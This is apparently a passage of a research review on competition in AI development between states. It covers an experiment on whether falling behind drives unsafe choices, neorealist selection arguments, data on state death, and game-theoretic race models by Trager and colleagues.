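Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found practically no difference (an effect size of 0.03 standard deviations). They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe choices, but found that they did not.

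The researchers added the 10 per cent condition later. Unsafe play was about a third of a standard deviation higher there, a small to moderate effect. But 69 per cent of the participants in that condition came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. The differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

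A rival's previous move predicted behaviour better. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen UNSAFE. In an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People may therefore have been responding to each other's recklessness, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

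The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen SAFE, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing UNSAFE next by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in a regression that included the player's first move, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in one that left it out. For players who had just chosen UNSAFE against a safe rival, each step of lead was estimated to raise those odds. All of these analyses were exploratory, chosen after the researchers saw that their original predictions had failed. Pham and colleagues also note that winners had chosen UNSAFE 16 percentage points more often than losers, as one would expect when unsafe moves are faster.

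The evolutionary model could match the human choices more closely only when selection was very weak and strategies often changed at random. With those settings, payoffs have little influence on which strategies spread. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people respond to their rivals, but gives little support to the sharp thresholds the theory predicts.

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Most models tended to play in only a few ways, while people showed all eleven patterns the researchers identified. GPT-5.4-nano was more varied, but about half of its games fitted none of those patterns. Language models are thus a poor substitute for human players, and a study's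 result could depend largely on which model it uses.

The human players were an imperfect substitute for governments. They made quick decisions alone, for a bonus of at most £5. The rules also made losing unusually safe, since players who finished behind kept all their earnings from the rounds and ran no risk of a setback, however reckless they had been. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, winning was so dangerous that staying slightly behind was the better strategy.

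## Does international competition weed out cautious or reckless states?

In an evolutionary model, successful strategies spread because players copy one another. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made a similar argument about real states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding work of neorealism. If states that cut precautions do better than careful ones, his argument implies that careful states will eventually have to cut them too or lose their place among the leading powers.

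### Waltz's argument

Waltz began with anarchy, which leaves each state to look after itself. He assumed that states want at least to survive, since a state that doesn't survive can pursue no other aim. He did not assume that they pursue survival intelligently. According to *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009), he told a 2008 conference, "I don't like the word rationality."

Waltz relied on competition instead. A state that neglects its defences or fails to find allies becomes vulnerable to its rivals and suffers for it. In a passage that Mearsheimer quotes, Waltz wrote that states which follow "accepted and successful practices" tend to do better, and that the others "fall by the wayside". Governments also watch what happens to their neighbours and copy what works. States with different histories and constitutions therefore come to behave alike, much as firms in the same market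 adopt similar ways of keeping costs down.

This argument does not address safety, so it implies that an AI race will weed out cautious states only if we also assume that cutting precautions is a successful practice and that penalties for caution are frequent enough to change what governments do.

Waltz observed that few states die, while many firms do. He said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM over the next hundred years. His list of states included the Soviet Union, which broke up twelve years later.

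### How often do states die?

Tanisha Fazal, another political scientist, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About half of the countries on a world map from 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of her book *State Death* (2007). In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she wrote that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

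The totals vary with the version of the data. According to study notes that Knowt published on an earlier article of hers, there were 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, or about one in four, and most were violent.

The danger to each state in any one year was small, even though these figures suggest a harsh environment. If there were about 65 states and one died every three years, each had roughly a 1 in 200 chance of dying in a given year.

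State deaths also depended less on policy than the selection argument requires. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a weak connection between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, so neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland in the eighteenth century, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia.

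Recognition also affected whether states survived. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers died more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates.

The elimination of states can favour caution or recklessness only if a state's strategy affects whether it survives. A government cannot move its country out from between two rivals, and it has limited influence over whether distant empires recognise it, so cautious and reckless governments in the same position would often have had the same outcome.

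Fazal also reports that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later regained their independence, and that nationalist resistance to the conqueror made this more likely. Poland regained its independence after more than a century.

After 1945, states rarely conquered one another outright. Exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990, which an American-led coalition reversed. Governments that wanted to control another country more often replaced its leaders and left its borders alone, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam did in Cambodia in 1978. Fazal also counts some such occupations as violent state deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

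She attributes the decline in conquest mainly to a norm against it, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and had the power to defend. Nuclear weapons, growing trade and the memory of the Second World War made the norm easier to keep.

In *How States Die*, Lemke defines a state more broadly. According to Gleditsch, Lemke's data go back to 1810 and include contenders that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke finds that only these contenders became less likely to die after 1945, though a norm between sovereign states should not protect them. He studied only the developing world, so the decline that Fazal found among sovereign states may have occurred mostly in developed countries.

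Neither explanation is well established. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) complained that political scientists had not adequately studied why states die.

### Is conquest coming back?

If the norm against conquest failed, states would face more of the danger that Waltz described. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Fazal warned that the war could lead more states to use force to change borders. She thought a small violation that states accepted might do more lasting harm to the norm than a large one they rejected. In *Conquest Is Back*, published in March 2025, she described the norm as "now crumbling". She still considered the invasion an outlier, because Russia had tried to capture an entire country, but she expected Russian gains to tempt other powers.

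In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) see a wider collapse of the rules against force, citing President Trump's threats to take territory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, credits the ban on aggressive war with remarkable success in preventing armed conflict between great powers. But it also finds that powerful states and their allies had been weakening the ban for decades by breaking it.

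In *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) disputes the history behind much of this alarm. European empires brutally subjugated non-European peoples in the nineteenth century, yet took no colonial territory from one another between 1815 and 1914. Britain came close to war with Russia in 1885 and with France in 1898, but it fought neither of them over colonial territory. Goettlich therefore thinks that governments are more likely to change how they apply the rule against conquest than to abandon it.

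Even the gloomier forecasts mostly concern countries that are not competing to build the most capable AI. Fazal expects the states that border great powers to face the highest risk. Taiwan matters to AI because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the threat to it comes from China's claim to the island and has nothing to do with how carefully anyone tests AI systems. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and for the moment neither could conquer the other without unbearable losses.

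### What happens with only a few players?

The evolutionary race models usually have about 100 players. Far fewer states compete at the front of AI development, and luck has more influence in a small group.

Suppose that one player out of *N* tries a new strategy, which always pays slightly more than the old one. The players copy each other by the same rule as in the race models. Eventually, either everybody uses the new strategy or nobody does. The probability that it takes over is

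(1 − e^(−*d*)) / (1 − e^(−*Nd*)),

where *d* is the difference in payoff multiplied by the strength of selection.

The same formula gives the probability that a gambler who starts with one chip reaches *N* chips before running out. Each time the number of followers changes, the new strategy is e^*d* times as likely to gain one as to lose one. If *d* is zero, the game is fair and the new strategy takes over with probability 1/*N*. Even a good strategy can die out by chance early on, because it starts with only one follower.

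At *d* = 0.1, a strategy gains a follower about 10 per cent more often than it loses one. The table applies the formula to that advantage and to an equal disadvantage, as an illustration:

| Players | Takeover by pure chance | With a small advantage (*d* = 0.1) | With a small disadvantage (*d* = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 24.2% | 16.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 0.0005% |

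Among 100 players, the better strategy is 9.5 times as likely to take over as it would be by chance, and the worse one almost never does. Among five players, that ratio falls to 1.2, and the worse strategy takes over about one time in six. There are only a few great powers, so if they all ended up reckless, that would be weak evidence that recklessness had served them well.

A large advantage matters even in a small group. At *d* = 1, the better strategy takes over among five players 64 per cent of the time, while a strategy that is worse by the same amount takes over only about 1 per cent of the time. So the small number of states makes small differences in payoff nearly irrelevant, but it does not protect a cautious country if caution puts it at a severe and constant disadvantage.

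The formula gives the final outcome but not the time it takes. If strategies could spread only when a state died and a copy of a more successful state replaced it, they would spread very slowly. At the average death rate from 1816 to 1945, a group of five states would lose a member about every 40 years. A strategy that began in one state would need at least four replacements to take over the group, which would take roughly 160 years.

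### Copying without dying

Although states rarely die, Waltz thought they could still come to behave alike because they learn from each other, a process he called socialization. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on his book, the result is that states are more alike in conduct than in culture, regime or history.

João Resende-Santos tested this idea in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), a study of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Prussia's victory over France in 1871 made the German army the model for other armies. Chile hired German officers in the 1880s to rebuild its forces, and its rival Argentina did the same some years later. Brazil faced less danger from its neighbours and reformed its army later and less thoroughly. The German system spread through imitation, without any of these countries having to disappear.

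Imitation can thus work within a decade or two, and probably faster today, but the problem of small numbers remains. Players already copy each other in the formula above, so its results for five players apply to imitation as much as to conquest.

To copy successful policies, governments also have to see which ones work. The South American states knew how well the German army fought because it had just fought a major war. The benefits of AI precautions are much harder to observe. Suppose two states skip their safety tests, and each runs a 10 per cent risk of a serious accident over ten years. If the risks are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that neither has an accident in that time. Other governments would then see two fast competitors and no accidents, and might copy a policy that is worse on average. A single conspicuous accident could instead make them all more careful than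 the average risk justified.

Selection might also work through leaders. Voters, party colleagues or army officers can remove a leader whose policy has failed, and they do so far more often than states cease to exist. But they can only react to failures they notice, so a leader who visibly falls behind a rival is probably more likely to be removed than one who took a serious risk that didn't end in disaster.

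### Recklessness has ruined states too

Strong competition would not necessarily favour reckless states. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder examined great powers that kept expanding after expansion had begun to do them more harm than good. Germany and Japan are the clearest cases. Each provoked a coalition of enemies stronger than itself, and in 1945 each lost control of its foreign policy to occupying powers, which meets Fazal's definition of state death.

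Waltz argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that states run risks if they have too little power or too much. Weakness may invite an attack, while excessive strength may lead other states to arm and join forces. On this view, competition harms states that neglect their security as well as those that frighten others.

Snyder's cases also raise doubts about how much states learn. Germany lost a war against a large coalition in 1918 and started another 21 years later. Snyder blamed domestic groups that profited from expansion and persuaded their countries that conquest would make them safer. If international competition reliably eliminated ruinous policies, this one should not have returned to Germany so soon.

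The coalitions that stopped Germany and Japan, however, have no obvious counterpart in a race to build AI. An invasion alarms other states immediately and gives them a reason to unite against the invader. But rivals may never learn that a laboratory skipped a safety test, and if they do, they may skip their own tests to keep up.

### When the disaster hits everyone

Selection depends on differences between players' payoffs, so a loss that falls equally on all players doesn't affect which strategy spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that among five states a cautious one earns 10 and a reckless one earns 12, but each reckless state also exposes all five to accidents that reduce each state's payoff by 3.

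If all five states are cautious, each gets 10. If one becomes reckless, its own payoff falls to 9, so a government that thought it through would stay cautious. But the other four get 7 each, so a government that copies whoever is doing best would follow the reckless state, even though that state has made itself worse off. Each further switch leaves the reckless states 2 points ahead of the cautious ones and lowers the payoff of every state that does not switch. When all five are reckless, each gets −3.

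The danger is greatest for governments that judge their success by rank. States in Waltz's theory tend to do this because they compare themselves with rivals that may one day attack them.

Imitation would instead spread caution if accidents mainly harmed the careless state. If each reckless state in the example lost a further 3 points that the others did not lose, it would always score 1 point less than the cautious states.

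A disaster that killed every player would not favor cautious states over reckless ones, because nobody would be left to copy a better strategy. A more careful animal population from elsewhere can replace one that destroys itself, but there is only one international system. The historical record also cannot show whether competition protects against such disasters, because nobody would be alive to study a race that had ended in one.

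## What do models written for rival states say about leaders, laggards and secrecy?

Players in an evolutionary model copy whatever has worked and don't need to look ahead. Governments at least try to, and the political scientist Robert Trager co-wrote three models of races in which states anticipate their rivals. He and his co-authors used them to study when a laggard gambles on an unsafe technology, whether states take more care when they know each other's strength, and whether a leader can persuade a laggard to stop racing.

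### When does a laggard gamble?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both states observe these levels and then decide simultaneously whether to deploy the technology. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. If no attempt ends the race, each state has a fixed chance of gaining a level before the next period.

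An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or do neither. The state with the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally powerful. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and always works, which gives states a reason to wait. The winner receives 0 and the loser −*e*, where *e* is enmity. A disaster gives both states −1.

Suppose a laggard is at level 1 and a leader is at level 2, with risks taken from one of the paper's examples. The laggard can build only one version, and each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Suppose each attempt also has a 3 per cent chance of winning. The leader can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 13 per cent chance of winning. Either state's attempt therefore has a 14 per cent chance of ending the race.

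If the laggard is otherwise certain to lose, an attempt saves it from losing *e* in 14 per cent of cases but brings an expected loss of 0.11 from disasters. It therefore gambles if 0.14*e* is greater than 0.11, which requires an enmity *e* above about 0.79.

Two states that are both at level 2 have less reason to take risks. If they wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and can expect −*e*/2. Deploying the cautious version improves a state's expected payoff only if 0.14 × *e*/2 is greater than 0.01, which means an enmity above about 0.14. The safer position therefore depends on enmity:

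| Enmity | A laggard one level behind | Two states at level 2 | Safer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Waits | Wait | Neither carries any risk |
| 0.14 to about 0.79 | Waits | Deploy the cautious version | One state ahead |
| Above about 0.79 | Gambles | Deploy the cautious version | A tie |

The upper threshold is approximate, because a real laggard might catch up by waiting, and the leader might cause a disaster first. Stafford and colleagues prove that the same three zones exist when the cautious version is safe enough, the riskier one is moderately dangerous, and progress is either slow or fast. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's attempt will end the race, so a very hostile laggard still waits if its technology is too weak to have much effect.

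If the laggard takes risks to catch up, the leader may take more risk too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears in a version of the model where accidents harm only the state that causes them, but the main results remain.

The laggard's gamble is less sensible than Stafford and colleagues' term for such a laggard, "capable", might suggest. In the example above, its attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. It accepts those odds only because it considers losing nearly as bad as a disaster. The evidence that people behave this way is also weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found only a statistically fragile link between falling behind and recklessness. Because each player's risk was private, the experiment also could not show whether leaders rush to prevent a laggard's accident.

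If enmity is high, the model implies that other countries might reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice and would rather outsiders tried to reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model. Helping a weak laggard could also backfire if the help stopped too soon, because the laggard might then be strong enough to gamble but still too weak to be careful.

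### How safety research can increase the danger

In the same model, safety research that makes the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer may lead states to use it when they would otherwise have chosen a weaker version or waited. This is called risk compensation.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the cautious version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster per attempt. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, neither state needs to deploy anything while one is ahead, and both deploy only the cautious version if the laggard catches up. If that risk is below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

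Suppose safety research lowers the risk from 21 to 16 per cent. In the model, the overall probability of disaster then rises from about 4 per cent to 17 per cent. Further research would reduce it again, but even if the most powerful version became as safe as the cautious one, the overall risk would still be about 5 per cent.

These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium. When several equilibria exist, distrustful states might already be using the dangerous version, in which case safety research would help. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, for the same reason. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial safety advance until they can reduce the risk substantially. That would be difficult because researchers would need to know roughly how much risk each government would accept.

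### Does it help to know a rival's strength?

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how advanced its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when capabilities are unknown, private or public. The two states in their model have the same choices and payoffs as the teams in the racing-to-the-precipice model, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

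The new element is luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and its probability of winning is

1 / [1 + exp(−*m* × lead)],

where exp is the exponential function, the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is zero, the race is a coin toss. If it is infinite, the state with the higher performance always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Two states that know they are equally capable show what decisiveness does. If one lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. When its technology works, winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *m*ε*se*/4. It also loses ε/2, because it wins half the time and its technology is now slightly more likely to fail. In equilibrium the two amounts are equal, which gives *s* = 2/(*me*), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At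 an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher when decisiveness is infinite than when it is near zero, though the risk also rose sharply with decisiveness in most of their simulations.

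When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover a large gap between them compete less, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that do not know even their own capability are never at greater risk than states that know only their own.

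### Why the result differs from the 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge is often more dangerous than private knowledge, at least when enmity is high and capability matters enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a different result only because their model adds luck, which affects public and private races differently.

In a race without luck, two states that know they are equal both abandon their precautions, because the slightest advantage is enough to win. With even a little luck, they keep some precautions. The extra chance of winning that a state gets from a small cut in safety is proportional to *m*, which is lower when luck matters more. Reducing *m* from 20 to 10 therefore halves that gain and doubles the safety level.

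If a state does not know its rival's capability, a small cut in safety changes the result only if the rival happens to be close. The chance of that depends mainly on how widely capabilities vary. As long as luck is small compared with that variation, halving decisiveness barely changes the temptation to cut safety. As luck increases, races therefore become safer much faster when capabilities are public than when they are private, and eventually the public race is less dangerous.

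Even where public knowledge is more dangerous, the difference may be small. With infinite decisiveness and the values in the main example, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 per cent under both private and public knowledge. If μ is 2 instead of 1.44, the risk is 30 per cent under private knowledge and 38 per cent under public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, openness would be useful early in a race and secrecy would be safer later. A government could hardly follow that advice exactly, because decisiveness is hard to measure and a rival will still know what it learned earlier.

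Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as a historical example. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its programme. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race. The case fits their model imperfectly, because states in the model cannot bluff and because building more missiles is different from taking fewer precautions with each one.

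In an extension, the loser's technology also affects the risk. The probability of avoiding a disaster is then a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, a milder assumption than giving each system an independent chance of causing one. States still take less care, because part of the benefit of their precautions goes to the rival if it wins. If both safety levels count equally and capabilities are unknown, the formula for each state's safety level is multiplied by 1 − *e*/2, a reduction of 45 per cent at an enmity of 0.9.

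### Can a leader buy restraint with knowledge?

States in these two models cannot make agreements. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up the race and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build weapons.

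The leader begins some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both. The leader then decides how much of its knowledge to share. Any new discovery at the frontier might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. The first state to make the breakthrough benefits in every later period, and the other suffers a loss. Ordinary discoveries are useful too, especially to a state that has them to itself.

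Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader stops sharing once it makes the breakthrough. If either state breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently.

In the main example, the pact works at only one gap size:

| Leader's initial lead | Does the laggard keep the pact? | Does the leader keep the pact? |
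|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it would rather try to overtake | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it has too little to fear |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard would continue its research even with no hope of reaching the breakthrough first. In the example, a period of research brings such a laggard expected future benefits of about 3.4 and losses of 1.25, including the expected harm it suffers from its own accidents.

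A distant laggard would accept shared knowledge instead of racing, but the leader's promise to share is not credible. A leader that is very far ahead gains about 8.6 in present value by withholding one discovery, and loses only about 6.4 from the laggard's accidents and discoveries in the race that follows.

If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large gap between the leader and the laggard can prevent a race. The laggard may drop out without any agreement, or the leader may keep sharing to avoid the laggard's accidents. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no pact works, however large or small the gap.

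A larger penalty for losing can make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's penalty per period from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap between leader and laggard, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share anything. In the other two models, a larger penalty for losing never makes a race safer.

A leader could also offer the laggard money, but the gap between them would then grow with each discovery. Once the laggard was too far behind to return to the race, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this has reason to reject the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. Payments can still work in some cases, including a few where sharing does not.

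The pact can also survive some secrecy. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research without the leader's knowledge, though an accident would reveal it. The laggard may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is likely to be far off or accidents are very harmful. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. A run of bad luck can leave an honest leader with nothing to share, and the pact then collapses. Stafford and Trager test these two kinds of secrecy separately, but rival governments would probably face both at once.

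Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The original American and Soviet draft would have prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons without offering much in return. Other countries objected, including several that could probably have built such weapons within a decade, and the final version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager consider this a Goldilocks case, because these countries were close enough to worry the nuclear powers but not close enough to refuse the offer. They also acknowledge evidence that countries which receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons.

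The nuclear powers already had the weapons that they asked others to give up. Under a pact on transformative AI, the laggard would have to give up a technology that nobody yet had, and then trust the state that eventually got it. Salib thinks China would refuse this permanent second place. The pact also depends on a threat to race forever after a violation, and carrying out that threat would harm the state that did so. Both governments might prefer to negotiate again, and the threat would deter them less if they expected to.

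### Which results depend on the formulas?

The models differ on whether close races are dangerous. At high enmity, Stafford and colleagues find a tie safer than a race with a capable laggard. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the danger greatest when two states know they are equal, at least when decisiveness is high. In both models, greater capability lets a state perform equally well with less risk, but competition can remove that benefit in the second. Stafford and colleagues give tied states only a few versions to choose from, and if the most powerful one is dangerous enough, both choose the cautious version. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state can always give up a little safety for a slightly better chance of winning. When capabilities are public, its safety level depends on the gap between the states, not on their overall capability, so competition leads two equal states to give up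 the extra safety that greater capability would allow. The safety of a close race to build AI thus depends partly on whether small cuts in precautions could change who wins.

The effect of openness depends on decisiveness and on whether states can respond to what they learn. When states choose only once, information can change how hard they compete, but it cannot help them enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond and find that the value of openness depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low enough, firms do not keep pacing however quickly they can observe each other, and if it is high enough, they can keep pacing despite any delay. At risks in between, pacing can fail if new capabilities stay hidden for too long.

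Some of the precise thresholds come from simplifications. Stafford and Trager count knowledge in whole discoveries, so their finding that a lead of exactly two discoveries works has no direct real-world counterpart. The sudden jumps in risk in Stafford and colleagues' model occur because states can choose from only a few versions. The smooth effect of luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model comes from their formula for winning. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of formula, with an uncertainty parameter that is the inverse of decisiveness, so their work does not test whether another formula would give the same results.

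All three of Trager's models support the narrower conclusion that a laggard adds little danger if it knows it cannot win and has little else to gain from competing. The danger comes from a laggard that has a realistic chance of winning, or that values the technology even without winning. Because the models share an author and nobody has fitted them to data from real races, their agreement is only modest evidence. If Parrack is right that China trails the United States by a few months, it is probably too close to count as a hopeless laggard, although its much smaller supply of computing power could change that.

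## What changes when a player cannot leave the race?

A player with no hope of winning may leave the race. A firm can close its research programme, sell itself to a competitor or go bankrupt, which leaves the leader with one fewer rival. A state can also abandon its programme, but it cannot go out of business.

### How exit calms a race between firms

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms racing for a patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both could expect a loss. The firm that started first will also be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even with a rival in the race, and from then on it will never quit. The other firm foresees this, so it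 drops out at once, however small the head start.

A follower has a better chance of winning if it can jump ahead, either by being first to make a preliminary invention that the patent depends on or by catching up before the leader notices. In that case, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out.

Economists call a laggard's loss of motivation the discouragement effect. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, illustrates it with a race in which the first player to win three rounds takes a prize worth 1. In one version, a player's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total spending in that round. If each player needs one more win, each spends 0.25 and can expect a net gain of 0.25. If the leader needs one win and the laggard needs two, the next round is worth 0.75 to the leader, because winning brings the prize and losing leaves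 an even contest worth 0.25. The round is worth 0.25 to the laggard, which can at best draw level. By the standard formula for such contests, the leader then spends three times as much as the laggard, and their total spending in the round is about 0.19, compared with 0.5 in the even contest.

Models of patent races show similar patterns. Harris and Vickers found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows.

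Evenly matched players also compete harder when falling behind discourages them. Whoever loses the next round may give up, so winning it is worth more than the one-round lead it brings. Rivals who expect each other to quit after falling behind therefore have a reason to race hard at the start. Two states that expect each other to persist have less to gain from an early lead.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) show in *Hunting for the Discouragement Effect in Contests* that the effect has no robust theoretical basis in single-round contests, where differences between the players can raise total effort as well as lower it.

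None of these models includes accidents, and a firm that spends less on research is not necessarily more careful. But once its last serious rival has dropped out, a leader can delay for testing without risking the prize.

### Why a state may keep racing

Suppose a laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, and racing costs 3. A firm can expect to win 2 points on average, which is less than the cost, so it quits. Now suppose a state in the same position also loses 10 if its rival wins, whether or not it competed. If it quits, the rival is certain to win. Racing gives it a 20 per cent chance of gaining 10 instead of losing 10, which is worth 4, so it stays in. After the cost of racing, the expected payoffs in this illustration are:

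| | Races | Quits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | −1 | 0 |
| **State** | −9 | −10 |

The state expects a bad result whether it races or quits, and it races because quitting is slightly worse. More generally, let *p* be the chance of winning, *V* the prize, *L* the loss from a rival's victory and *k* the cost of racing. A firm that loses nothing when a rival wins races if *pV* > *k*, while a state races if *p*(*V* + *L*) > *k*. With the numbers above, the firm races if its chance of winning is more than 30 per cent, and the state races if its chance is more than 15 per cent.

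Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) analysed the same incentive in auctions in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*. In their model, a buyer suffers if a rival gets the object, even if the buyer refused to take part, because nobody can "escape to the moon". Such a buyer may be willing to pay extra, on top of the object's own value, to avoid the harm of a rival getting it.

Established firms can also be in this position. One of the paper's examples is an invention that lowers one company's costs and so takes sales from its competitors. But a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, and a new company with no other business has almost nothing to lose from a rival's success. States and firms therefore differ in degree, though the difference may be very large.

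Stopping does not protect a firm from a disaster its rival causes. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms advances its technology until it stops for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but its earnings fall as its rival advances, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. When the risk is high compared with the gains from further progress, each firm wants to stop only if the other does.

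If one firm stops early, the race is still safer in this model, because the other firm gains less from going further when its rival is far behind. With one set of the paper's values, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development. Two firms that advance together can go on to about 3.5, where the danger at any moment is nearly twice as high. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm always earns something after it stops, which might not be true of a state that has lost its independence.

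### Leaving one race

A state that cannot leave the international system can still leave a particular race. Sweden began to study nuclear weapons in 1945, and some of its military leaders wanted to build them, but it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 without having built any. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by 1989 and then dismantled them, as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left nearby Angola. Both countries kept their armed forces and their place in world politics.

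These cases show that a state can do without a powerful weapon that others have. They are weaker evidence about a race for first place, because neither country was trying to beat the United States or the Soviet Union, and neither superpower dropped out.

Other states can also pay a country to leave. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles, and by one estimate a working arsenal would have cost more than $5 billion a year to maintain. Jehiel and colleagues report that Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid in 1994 and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, while Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. In their model, a seller can earn most by selling to nobody and collecting payments from everyone who fears a sale. Ukraine also received assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States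 and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The missiles probably could not have prevented this, since Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, but governments considering a similar bargain are likely to remember the broken promise.

An alliance can replace racing if it reduces the harm a country would suffer from a rival's victory. In the example above, if the state's loss falls from 10 to 5, it gains nothing by racing, because 0.2 × (10 + 5) equals the cost of 3. If the loss falls below 5, the state quits. West Germany and Japan both had the industry to build nuclear weapons and relied on American protection instead. France belonged to the same alliance as West Germany but built its own weapons, partly because President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris.

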